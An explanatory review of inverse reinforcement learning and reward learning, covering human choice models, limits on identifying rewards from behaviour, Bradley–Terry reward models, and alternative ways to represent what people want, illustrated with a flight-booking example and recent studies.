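"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (Shah et al., 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn how a person plans, including their biases, instead of being told which bias to assume. In simulations, this sometimes inferred the person's rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. The paper recommends combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

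Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, applied roughly this middle approach to real people. They assumed that each person looks a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number changes with the situation. Their software learned both the reward function and the number of steps from the behaviour of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. On episodes it had not seen, the software correctly predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight.

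This is a clear gain in prediction, but it isn't evidence of a similar gain in knowing what people want. Kim and colleagues report that their learned reward function is consistent with the one from the standard method. A wrong human model can also predict well if the reward function absorbs its errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a test of this using standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited attention. The method could add a bonus for driving over ice to the reward function, and a driver who simply hadn't noticed the ice would then appear to enjoy driving on it.

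Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, changed the Boltzmann model itself. Suppose that a person can walk to work by several routes, that route B is the shortest, and that they have taken route A for four days. If the software already knows that the person wants a short walk, ordinary Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's mistake as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that people choose a whole policy at once, with

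P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy π can be expected to earn. After four days on route A, policies that take route A have become much more likely, so the model predicts route A again.

In a test on records of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players make soup together, Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as software trained on far more data to imitate people, and it adapted to each person in less than three minutes of play.

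The test relied on knowing the reward function, which is obvious in this game. Laidlaw and Dragan expect a model that predicts people better to also infer their rewards better, but they left testing this for later work. Their result still casts doubt on the standard assumption of Boltzmann rationality. If it can't explain people's choices when their goal is known, it seems unlikely that we could use it to infer an unknown goal reliably.

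### When a close vote hides a large difference

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a labeller prefers one answer to another equal the difference between the answers' scores. This is the two-option Boltzmann formula with the same β for every comparison. If labellers split almost evenly between two answers, the fitted scores will be almost equal.

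Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that an even split can mean two different things. The answers may really be about equally good. Or one may be much better in a way that is hard to see, such as when two fluent pieces of medical advice differ only in that one gives a dangerous dose. Xing's formula allows for both:

log-odds of choosing the first answer = η + β · Δ.

Δ is the difference in value that the labeller would find after thinking carefully. The attention multiplier β can now differ from one comparison to the next, and is small when the difference is hard to notice. η is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer on the left or the longer answer. The formula is loosely based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather only some of the available information because gathering it takes effort.

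With no default, log-odds of 0.1 mean that 52.5% of labellers choose the better answer. The same log-odds could come from a difference of 0.1 with β = 1, or from a difference of 5 with β = 0.02. The Bradley–Terry model always assumes something like the first case. The fitted scores will therefore give little weight to a quality that labellers rarely notice, even if they care about it a great deal. This makes the learned objective narrower in content.

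Uneven attention can even put the scores in the wrong order. In Xing's example, three answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers compare each pair equally often and have no defaults. The example works for a range of sizes, and one version is:

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
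| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority is right every time. Now fix C's score at 0 and call the other two scores a and b. When log-odds are small, fitting Bradley–Terry is almost the same as minimising the squared errors

(a − b − 0.1)² + (a − 0.1)² + (b − 0.5)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a − b = 0.2 and 2b − a = 0.4. The solution is a ≈ 0.27 and b ≈ 0.33, so B gets the highest score. This happens because B's advantage over C is unusually easy to see, and the model can fit the lopsided vote only by giving B a high score. A chatbot trained to maximise these scores would give answer B, although A is the best answer and wins both of its votes.

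Xing also shows that Bradley–Terry can fit the votes exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5. Equal attention and no defaults would make the sum zero. But a zero sum doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. If labellers favour familiar formats in a consistent way, the model can fit their votes perfectly with scores that include the familiar format as part of an answer's value.

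Collecting more votes doesn't separate people's values from their attention and defaults, because any values and any levels of attention can fit any set of votes if the defaults are chosen to match. This resembles the problem of planners and rewards, but it arises in the comparisons developers use to train chatbots. Even if the level of attention, β, is known and there are no defaults, the number of votes needed to find the better answer grows in proportion to 1/β² when β is low, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many votes.

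To look for loops in real data, Xing used 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on answers from two language models. The votes are a few years old and involve models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Xing removed ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Loops accounted for about 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. If each model had a single score, loops would account for 2.5% on average by chance, and for more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. It is therefore unlikely that any set of single scores generated these votes (p = 0.008).

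The effect is small, however, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The votes also combine many people and many prompts, which can produce loops even if everyone pays full attention. The test is therefore good evidence against a single score per model, but only weak evidence that attention is the reason.

Xing found more direct signs of uneven attention in a dataset where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task with known right answers. People differed by a factor of six in how strongly their choices responded to the same difference in closeness. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times contained information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not.

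Xing suggests that companies should record how long labellers take. This would be cheap, but it's unclear how well it would work for hidden flaws. A labeller who never notices the dangerous dose may take just as long as one who is deciding between two equally good answers.

### People who are still learning what they like

The human models so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while their choices are observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. One of its examples is someone who tries a range of film genres before discovering they like thrillers most. The viewer finds out how much they enjoyed each film, but the recommender has only a record of what they watched.

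What the recommender can learn depends on how the viewer learns. Suppose first that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average enjoyment they miss by not always picking the best genre shrinks to zero over time. The recommender can do almost as well as the viewer by suggesting whatever genre the viewer watched last. But it can't in general work out how the viewer feels about the other genres. A viewer who watches only thrillers might dislike everything else or like all genres equally, and would be a no-regret learner either way.

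The second kind of viewer is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimates of the genres' scores, which become more accurate over time. This viewer still sometimes watches the less enjoyable genres. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once the viewer has tried every genre, the recommender can estimate all the scores from the logarithms of the viewing frequencies. The average error shrinks towards zero if the viewer learns quickly enough. For example, with β = 1, someone who watches 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns scores thrillers about 0.7 above comedies and comedies about 1.1 above westerns.

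Knowing all the scores is more useful than knowing only the favourite, because the recommender can still help when there are no thrillers left to watch. But the calculation requires a value for β, which the viewing record doesn't supply. With β = 2, the same record would imply differences half as large.

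## Fitting an objective and finding what the data leave open

Given a record of choices and a model of how people choose, designers can look for a reward function that would explain the record. Usually a great many would, so every fitting procedure needs a rule for picking one. More data of the same kind often doesn't narrow the options.

### Ng and Russell's method and the zero reward

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* starts by characterising every reward function that makes the observed policy optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state the person is in, and call the action they take in each state a₁. That action is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to better states:

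P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a.

P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. V lists the discounted reward the person can expect from each state if they carry on as before. The current state's reward is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the condition, as Oh shows in the course slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Since V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where R is the reward function and I is the identity matrix, the condition is a list of linear inequalities on R.

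Setting R to zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because both sides are then zero. Someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently, so indifference fits any behaviour.

Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Multiplying every reward by ten makes the margin ten times wider, so the rewards also need a cap. Suppose someone always chooses a café over a library, and rewards must stay between −1 and +1. Maximizing the margin gives the café +1 and the library −1, even if the person only slightly prefers the café.

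*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the objection that led researchers away from margin-based methods. People make mistakes, and the recorded features leave out things they care about, so there may be no sensible reward function under which their behaviour earns more reward than every alternative.

### Maximum-entropy IRL

*Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as a driver's speed and number of lane changes. A policy that matches the expert's discounted total of each feature earns the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Matching the totals is enough to imitate the expert, but it doesn't identify the weights, and many policies may achieve it.

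Maximum-entropy IRL picks the most random of these policies, in order to assume as little as possible beyond the totals. The procedure is:

1. Add up each feature along the recorded paths, discounting later steps, and take the average.
2. Guess the weights. Work backwards from the end of the task to find how likely a person with those weights would be to take each action.
3. Work forwards to find the feature totals this behaviour would produce.
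4. Change each weight in proportion to the recorded total minus the predicted total. Repeat from step 2 until the totals match.

A hypothetical booking assistant has recorded one traveller's choices between pairs of daytime flights. When two flights differ only by $100 in price, the traveller picks the more expensive one 27% of the time. The software starts with a price weight of 0, which predicts 50%. The recorded share is 0.23 lower, so the software lowers the weight, perhaps to −0.23, which brings the prediction down to 44%. It continues until the prediction reaches 27%, at a weight of about −1.0 per $100. When one flight is an hour longer, the traveller picks it 38% of the time, which gives a weight of about −0.5 per hour.

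This gives the same result as choosing the weights that make the recorded choices most likely under a softmax formula like the Boltzmann one. An early version of the method, fitted to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing.

### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL updates the probability of each candidate reward function, as in the rug example:

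P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(choices | R).

The designer supplies the prior, P(R), which describes which reward functions are plausible before any choices are observed. The Boltzmann formula supplies the second factor. There are too many reward functions to list, so the software moves among them at random, visiting the more probable ones more often, and treats the ones it visits as a sample.

The zero reward fits badly here because it predicts that the traveller is equally likely to choose either of any two flights. If the traveller picked the more expensive flight 27 times out of 100, a weight of −1.0 makes that record about 60,000 times more likely than a weight of 0 does. So the zero reward fits any set of choices only if the designer assumes that people never make mistakes.

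Ng and Russell's margin method is a special case of this approach. It finds the most probable reward function under a prior in which most scores are likely to be close to zero. A designer who uses the method implicitly makes that assumption.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

For a chatbot, the record is a list of pairs of answers with one marked as better. Developers run both answers through the reward model, subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score to get Δ, and calculate the logistic loss:

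loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))].

The loss for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the labeller's choice. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. Pairs scored in the wrong order affect these adjustments most, while pairs already scored far apart in the right order have very little effect.

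Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but to score an answer it divides the answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm and multiplies by a constant.

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the reward that a language model had absorbed during RLHF. They treated the model's answers after RLHF as chosen and its answers before RLHF as rejected. With scores linear in the weights, each pair requires only that the chosen answer score at least as high as the rejected one, so all-zero weights fit again. Patel and colleagues also required a minimum gap between the two scores on pairs that the reward model misranked or scored almost equally, and proved that this shrinks the set of weights that fit.

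A smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true weights, and the proof doesn't guarantee this. Two answers may have similar scores because they are about equally good, in which case requiring a gap between the scores is a mistake. Still, in toxicity tests, retraining models with the recovered reward reduced toxicity more than retraining with a standard IRL reward, and nearly as much as retraining with the true reward.

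### A fit that passes its tests

The booking assistant now has weights of −1.0 per $100 and −0.5 per hour. Suppose that these are exactly right, but the traveller would also lose 3 units on any overnight flight. No menu in the record contained one. The assistant gets access to a wider range of flights and compares two of them:

| Flight | Fitted value | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight, $250, 7 hours | −2.5 − 3.5 = −6 | −6 − 3 = −9 |
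| Daytime, $400, 6 hours | −4 − 3 = −7 | −7 |

It books the overnight flight. This leaves the traveller 2 units worse off, which is as bad as paying an extra $200. The fitted weights predict that the traveller would pick the overnight flight 73% of the time, but the true figure is 12%.

The usual safeguard is to hold back part of the record and check whether the fitted weights predict it. They would pass this test, because when both flights are in the daytime, the missing 3 units apply to neither and the predictions are exactly right. Testing on a million more daytime choices would give the same result. Overnight weights of −3, 0 and +5 all fit the record equally well, and the assistant uses 0 only because nobody specified another value.

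Bayesian software could do better here if the designer had included overnight flights as a feature. If the prior treats the three weights as independent, the record doesn't change the software's probability distribution for the overnight weight. That distribution might range from −5 to +5, which the assistant could treat as a reason to ask before booking. Without the feature, the software can't represent this uncertainty.

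### What stays open with the right human model

Behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from how they choose. Even if the designer has found the right human model, at least three things can remain open.

One thing the data leave open is the scale of the traveller's preferences. As with the tea and coffee drinkers, the fitted flight weights are products of β and the preferences, so a designer who doesn't know β can't separate the two. This matters when two people travel together, because an assistant that adds up their scores could give more influence to the more careful chooser.

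Another is potential shaping, which can change the rewards along the way without changing what anyone should do. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Along any path, the amount added for reaching a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. The discounted total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no action can affect that.

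For example, a traveller can reach Lisbon directly or through Madrid. If Φ is 10 for Madrid and 0 everywhere else, and γ = 0.9, arriving in Madrid earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Leaving one step later subtracts 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9, so the trip's total is unchanged. A traveller with the new reward function would love arriving in Madrid and hate leaving it, but would book the same flights.

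The last is any attribute that never varied within a menu, as with overnight flights. Attributes that always vary together cause a milder form of this problem. If every flight that cost $100 more was also an hour shorter, we could estimate only the combined effect, −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. Weights of −0.5 for price and 0 for time would fit just as well, as would −2.0 and −1.5.

### Which ambiguities matter

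*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that some ambiguity about the reward remains even with infinite demonstrations or comparisons of paths. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the learned reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general way to check whether it matters for a particular use.

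All possible reward functions can be sorted into groups in two ways. In the first, two reward functions share a group if they would produce the same data, so no amount of that data can distinguish them. In the second, they share a group if they would lead to the same result in the intended use, such as the same best policy. The data are good enough for that use if every group from the first sorting fits inside a single group from the second.

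In the flight example, reward functions that differ only in the overnight weight share a group in the first sorting. If the assistant will book only daytime flights, they also share a group in the second sorting, and the ambiguity is harmless. If the assistant can book any flight, they lead to different bookings.

Skalse and Abate then apply this to the usual human models. They assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy, including what they would do with menus they have never seen, which is a much better record than the assistant has. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, or behaves as maximum-entropy IRL assumes, only two kinds of change to the reward function would leave the policy the same. One is potential shaping, and the other is redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward.

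Neither affects how policies rank in the environment where the person was observed. A person who always chooses optimally reveals less, because their choices usually don't show how they would rank the options they rejected.

A change of environment removes these guarantees. Suppose a flight is late 10% of the time and its average value to the traveller is 0. The traveller might value both outcomes at 0, or might value arriving on time at +1 and arriving late at −9, which also averages to 0 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). If a strike raises the share of late flights to 50%, the average stays at 0 in the first case but falls to −4 in the second. An assistant that learned only the original average has no basis for deciding whether to avoid the flight.

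Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem with potential shaping. With γ = 0.5, the reward function with the spurious feelings about Madrid still gives the traveller 9 points on arrival, but the 10 points lost on leaving now count for only 5. An assistant would treat the stop in Madrid as worth 4 points and might add it to trips for no reason.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between reward functions with a distance that ignores scale, potential shaping and redistribution. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they are exact opposites. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, reward functions that fitted the old data equally well can be the maximum distance apart. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

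A tiny change can matter this much because the scores can be enormous and still cancel out. With +1,000 for arriving on time and −9,000 for arriving late, the average is 0 when 10% of flights are late and −100 when 11% are. Swapping the signs turns the −100 into +100. Few travellers feel that strongly about punctuality, and a cap on the scores would limit the damage from small changes. However, Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis still holds when they add assumptions about which reward functions are likely.

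*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2018 experiment which shows that handling potential shaping explicitly can help in practice. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A method that imitated expert movements failed completely. Their method fitted the reward and Φ with separate networks, and the robot used the fitted reward to learn a new way of crawling.

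The theory behind this guarantees success only if actions have predictable results and rewards depend on states alone. Flight booking meets neither condition, because flights run late and the price depends on which flight the traveller books.

### How wrong the human model may be

Skalse and Abate also ask what happens if the person doesn't choose the way the software assumes. The answer depends on how much the designer needs to learn.

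If the designer needs only the best policy, software that assumes Boltzmann rationality works for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often, whatever the exact probabilities. This includes people who are careful about some decisions and careless about others, but not someone whose most frequent action is a mistake, such as a traveller who usually books a tight connection and usually misses it.

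If the designer needs the whole ranking of policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong value of β, which has to be the same for all of the person's decisions. Maximum-entropy IRL has a similar limitation. Software that assumes people are optimal tolerates neither kind of error.

Under every standard model, if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be more than 0.5 away from the true one, which is a very large distance on the 0-to-1 scale. All of these models discount at a constant rate, but a large body of research finds that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. The discount factor in the software is therefore bound to be wrong to some extent.

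These results seem to conflict with a theorem by Hong and colleagues, in which a small error in the human model causes only a small error in the reward parameters. Skalse and Abate doubt the theorem's assumptions and dispute its measure of error, the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. On this measure, preferring daytime flights by 0.001 points is very close to preferring overnight flights by 0.001 points, but the two preferences lead to opposite bookings.

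Skalse and Abate also use this last case to prove that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. The traveller picks the daytime flight 50.02% of the time in one version and 49.98% in the other. But a traveller who cares this little loses almost nothing from the wrong booking. The result is more worrying for a designer who needs the correct ranking than for one who wants to avoid large losses. The results on discounting and transition probabilities are harder to dismiss, because they also apply to people with strong preferences.

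### What economists add

Economists have fitted dynamic discrete choice models, which use the same choice formula, since the 1980s. *Gradients can train reward models* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) treats fitting these models to existing records as the same problem as maximum-entropy IRL.

Economists explain the randomness differently. In their model, the person always picks the option with the highest value, r(s, a) + ε(a), where the person can see ε(a) but the economist can't. The choices therefore look random to the economist, and if the ε(a) terms follow a Gumbel distribution, they have exactly the softmax probabilities.

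Both explanations give the same fitted weights, but a helper needs to know which one is right. On 27% of trips, the traveller picks the flight that costs $100 more. If these choices are slips, an assistant that always books the cheaper flight saves the traveller an average of $27 per trip. In the economists' model, the more expensive flight was better on those occasions, perhaps because a meeting ended late. Always booking the cheaper flight would then cost the traveller an average of log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31 units, or about $31 per trip, compared with letting them choose.

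Economists also state explicitly which assumptions they use to get a unique answer. In each state, choice probabilities determine only the differences between the values of actions. With five actions, there are four independent differences but five unknown rewards, so economists need one more assumption. They commonly fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for example by setting the reward for not travelling to 0.

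*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a recent example with readers of serialised fiction, who can stop at any episode. Lee and colleagues (2026) set the value of stopping to 0. This let them separate how much people enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to the next one, without assuming that rewards depend only on states, which the robot experiment's guarantee requires. But an anchor like this can be wrong. Staying at home, for example, isn't worth 0 in a week when builders are working in the kitchen. A wrong anchor can do harm because the model will still fit the choices perfectly, so the fit won't reveal the error.

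The same sort of assumption can sometimes make up for missing variation. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has hardly changed, so there are no data on what Danes would do under a low one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Simulating untried taxes is plausible here because buyers presumably treat a tax as part of the price, and prices differ between cars. The booking assistant has no similar assumption for inferring preferences about overnight flights from choices of daytime ones.

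Inferring people's rewards from their choices also requires an assumption about their beliefs. Economists often assume that people's expectations match the real probabilities. If economists know the rewards instead, they can infer the beliefs from the choices. Researchers have done this with professional tennis players by assuming that the server wants to win the game, then inferring how the server thinks the direction of each serve affects the chances of winning.

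### Looking for the gaps

A designer can find some of the gaps before collecting more data by tabulating the differences between the options in each recorded menu, with one column for each known attribute. If a column contains only zeros, that attribute never varied within a menu, and its weight is unknown. If one column is always a fixed multiple of another, only the combined effect of the two attributes is known. In the flight example, the overnight column would be all zeros, so the assistant could ask the user before booking an overnight flight.

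The next step is to vary the menus. The assistant could show the traveller some overnight flights and let them choose. This would do the traveller little harm, because they can always decline. How much the assistant learns from each choice depends on the price. At the same price and length as a daytime flight, the traveller would pick the overnight one only about 5% of the time. If it were $300 cheaper, they would pick it half the time. Reaching the same precision at equal prices would take about five and a half times as many choices. The assistant doesn't know the $300 figure in advance, so it should try a range of discounts.

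Varying the menus doesn't show what happens in a different environment, so the designer can also observe the person in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. If the unreliable flight has an average value of 0 when 10% of flights are late and −4 when a strike raises that to 50%, the only values that fit both averages are +1 for arriving on time and −9 for arriving late. This assumes that the traveller knew about the strike and that their tastes stayed the same.

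Some attributes are too rare or too costly to vary on purpose, so the designer has to ask about them. One good question is "How much cheaper would an overnight flight have to be before you took it?", because the answer, $300, converts directly into 3 units. If the traveller later turns down an overnight flight that is $400 cheaper, that is a reason to doubt the answer. An open question, such as "What would make you cancel a booking?", can also reveal attributes missing from the record, like a late-night walk from the airport bus.

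## Choosing a form for the inferred wants

The booking assistant stores what it has learned as two numbers, −1.0 per $100 and −0.5 per hour, and adds them up to score each flight. A single score is the usual way to store what someone wants, but a designer can choose others:

| Form | What it can express | What it loses | How a system acts on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score | A complete ranking, with the size of each gap | The reasons behind the ranking, and the fact that some options are hard to compare | Picks the highest score |
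| Vector of attributes | How much of each thing an option offers | How the attributes trade off, unless weights come with them | Applies weights or some other rule |
| Distribution over reward functions | Which wants are well established and which are guesses | Anything that no candidate reward function includes | Averages the candidates, acts cautiously or asks |
| Preference relation | Cycles, and pairs that nobody has ranked | Usually the strength of each preference | Compares options in pairs, with a rule for cycles |
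| Written statements | Reasons, conditions and exceptions | Exact weights and a fixed meaning | Has a language model read them and decide |

### What a single score leaves out

A score is compact and applies to options that nobody has compared before. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) counts this as an advantage over a list of comparisons, which gives little guidance about new options. But the paper also describes wants that scores handle badly.

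A reward function scores each step using only the current state, so it can't reward someone for keeping a promise, such as visiting a friend because they said last week that they would. A designer can add "promised to visit" to the state, but only if they think of it. A utility function over whole histories doesn't have this limit, but a person's choices then reveal very little about it. For any shopping record, for example, a function that gives 1 to exactly that shopping and 0 to everything else will fit.

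Scores also cannot represent what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preferential gaps. Suppose someone could stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither, without thinking the two are equally good. If the options were exactly equal, an extra $100 for moving would make them prefer to move, but with a gap it wouldn't. Two numbers are either equal or different, so scoring the options turns the gap into a tie or a preference.

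A vector keeps security and freedom separate, so the software can represent that each option is better in one way. It can also discard any option that is worse than another in every way. Zhou, Chen and He (2026) point out in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that the vector alone doesn't determine what to do after that. They accept a single score where the attributes are measurable, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade against each other on a common scale. Price and travel time usually meet these conditions, but privacy often doesn't, because a helpful answer doesn't make up for leaking somebody's medical records.

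Methods such as Bayesian IRL produce a distribution over reward functions, which records how uncertain the software is about what a person wants. This uncertainty affects a booking assistant's behaviour only if the assistant can ask the traveller or gives extra weight to bad outcomes. If it just averages the candidate reward functions, and their weights for overnight flights average 0, it still books the overnight flight.

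If people usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A, perhaps because of limited attention, giving each option a single score can't reproduce their choices, but a table of win rates can. The table is hard to act on because every option loses to another. If each win is by 60% to 40%, the software could pick each option a third of the time, and no fixed option would then beat its picks more than half the time. It shouldn't keep swapping its current option for the one preferred to it, because an agent that pays $1 for each swap will have spent $3 by the time it returns to the option it started with.

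### Feeds ranked by weighted values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested a vector of weighted attributes on people's own Twitter feeds. They used a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which lists 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and places conflicting values on opposite sides of a circle. GPT-4o rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and a post's score is

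w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉,

where w is the weight and v the rating. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the rest to 0. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser, rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement, scores 4. A post about a promotion, rated 6 for achievement alone, scores −3.

In the first of two experiments in 2025, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled versions of their feed, one in Twitter's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and tried to identify the value-ranked one. They were right in 76.1% of trials, against 50% for guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider, but only 61.5% if they had changed more.

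So the weights affect the feed in ways that people can see, although the effect is harder to recognise when several values are combined. But people can recognise a feed without being better off with it, and the experiments did not measure whether they were. Among the 47 participants who could move every slider, the settings correlated only modestly with the questionnaire answers (0.39 on average), perhaps because people don't want their feed to mirror everything they value in life.

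Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum can't express preferences about combinations, such as wanting to see caring only in political posts. The ratings also don't distinguish a post that attacks a value from one that has nothing to do with it, because both get 0. Someone who gives tolerance the maximum weight therefore can't use that weight to rank an intolerant post below a cat video.

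Software can also learn the weights from choices. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores answers on written criteria and fits weights that predict how people rank the answers. A developer can then see how much each criterion counts relative to the others. In tests with Gemma and Qwen models, the resulting rankings agreed with those of ordinary reward models about as closely as those models agreed with each other. According to the paper, closer agreement wouldn't necessarily be better, since ordinary reward models can reward flattery.

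The attributes can come from users. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people explained their choices in their own words, and language models condensed the explanations into a few named scales, each with a description of both ends. Everyone shares the scales but has their own weights, which makes individual preferences more efficient to learn.

### Written statements about a person

A general user model is a list of sentences about a person, which software writes based on their computer use. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built one that works from screenshots, emails or almost anything else a language model can read. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the software might write that the user has an invitation, with confidence 1.0, and that they need to buy or rent a suit, with confidence 0.4. When new evidence arrives,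 the software looks up related sentences and revises them. The user can read, edit or delete any sentence.

Sentences can describe wants that are awkward to score. One participant's user model recorded that they enjoyed planning trips. Gumbo, the assistant built on the model, therefore suggested changes to their honeymoon schedule instead of writing a full plan. A score for itineraries would miss this preference, because a perfect itinerary would get the same score no matter who planned it.

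In the first test, the software read 200 emails from each of 18 people, who judged 76% of the sampled statements to be true. Every statement with the maximum confidence was true. Shaikh and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.17 for the confidence levels. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. In the second test, five people used Gumbo for five days and judged 79% of statements to be true, but the Brier score was 0.28.

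Neither result is as well calibrated as Shaikh and colleagues suggest. Putting 76% on every statement in the first test would have scored about 0.18. In the second, putting 50% on every statement would have scored 0.25, which is better than the software did. The errors came mostly from underconfidence, which is safer for an assistant than overconfidence, but the numbers are not yet good probabilities. The software also made some confident errors, such as treating a phishing email as evidence of one person's interests.

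Gumbo doesn't act on the sentences directly. It shows the user a suggestion if

P·B − (1 − P)·C₁ > −P·C₂,

where P is the probability that the suggestion is useful, B is its benefit, C₁ is the cost of a useless interruption, and C₂ is the cost of missing a useful suggestion. With P = 0.4, B = 5, C₁ = 3 and C₂ = 1, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is −0.4, so Gumbo interrupts. The language model estimates all four numbers after reading the statements. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent. Another 21% were on the right track, but Gumbo failed to carry them out.

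### Principles extracted from comparisons

Software can also turn a large set of comparison labels into a short list of principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, did this in five steps:

1. A language model looks at a pair of answers and the label, and suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The software groups rules that say nearly the same thing.
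3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to all the pairs.
5. The software keeps the rules that best match the labels.

Findeis and colleagues tested the rules by giving them to a language model and having it predict labels for new pairs. In one test, they reversed all the labels, so that the worse answer usually "won". GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed labels without the rules, but 66% with rules extracted from 65 pairs. In a larger version of the test, it matched 34% without rules and 61% with them. The rules therefore carried information about the preferences, even when those went against the model's own. But Findeis and colleagues call the list a "lossy" compression and note that other lists could explain the same labels.

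Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that such a list doesn't by itself determine a decision. If it contains "prefer the more accurate answer" and "prefer the shorter answer", it doesn't settle what to do when the longer answer is more accurate. They compared two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the list and chose. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The language model matched people's choices on 64.5% of new pairs, and the majority vote on 60.7%.

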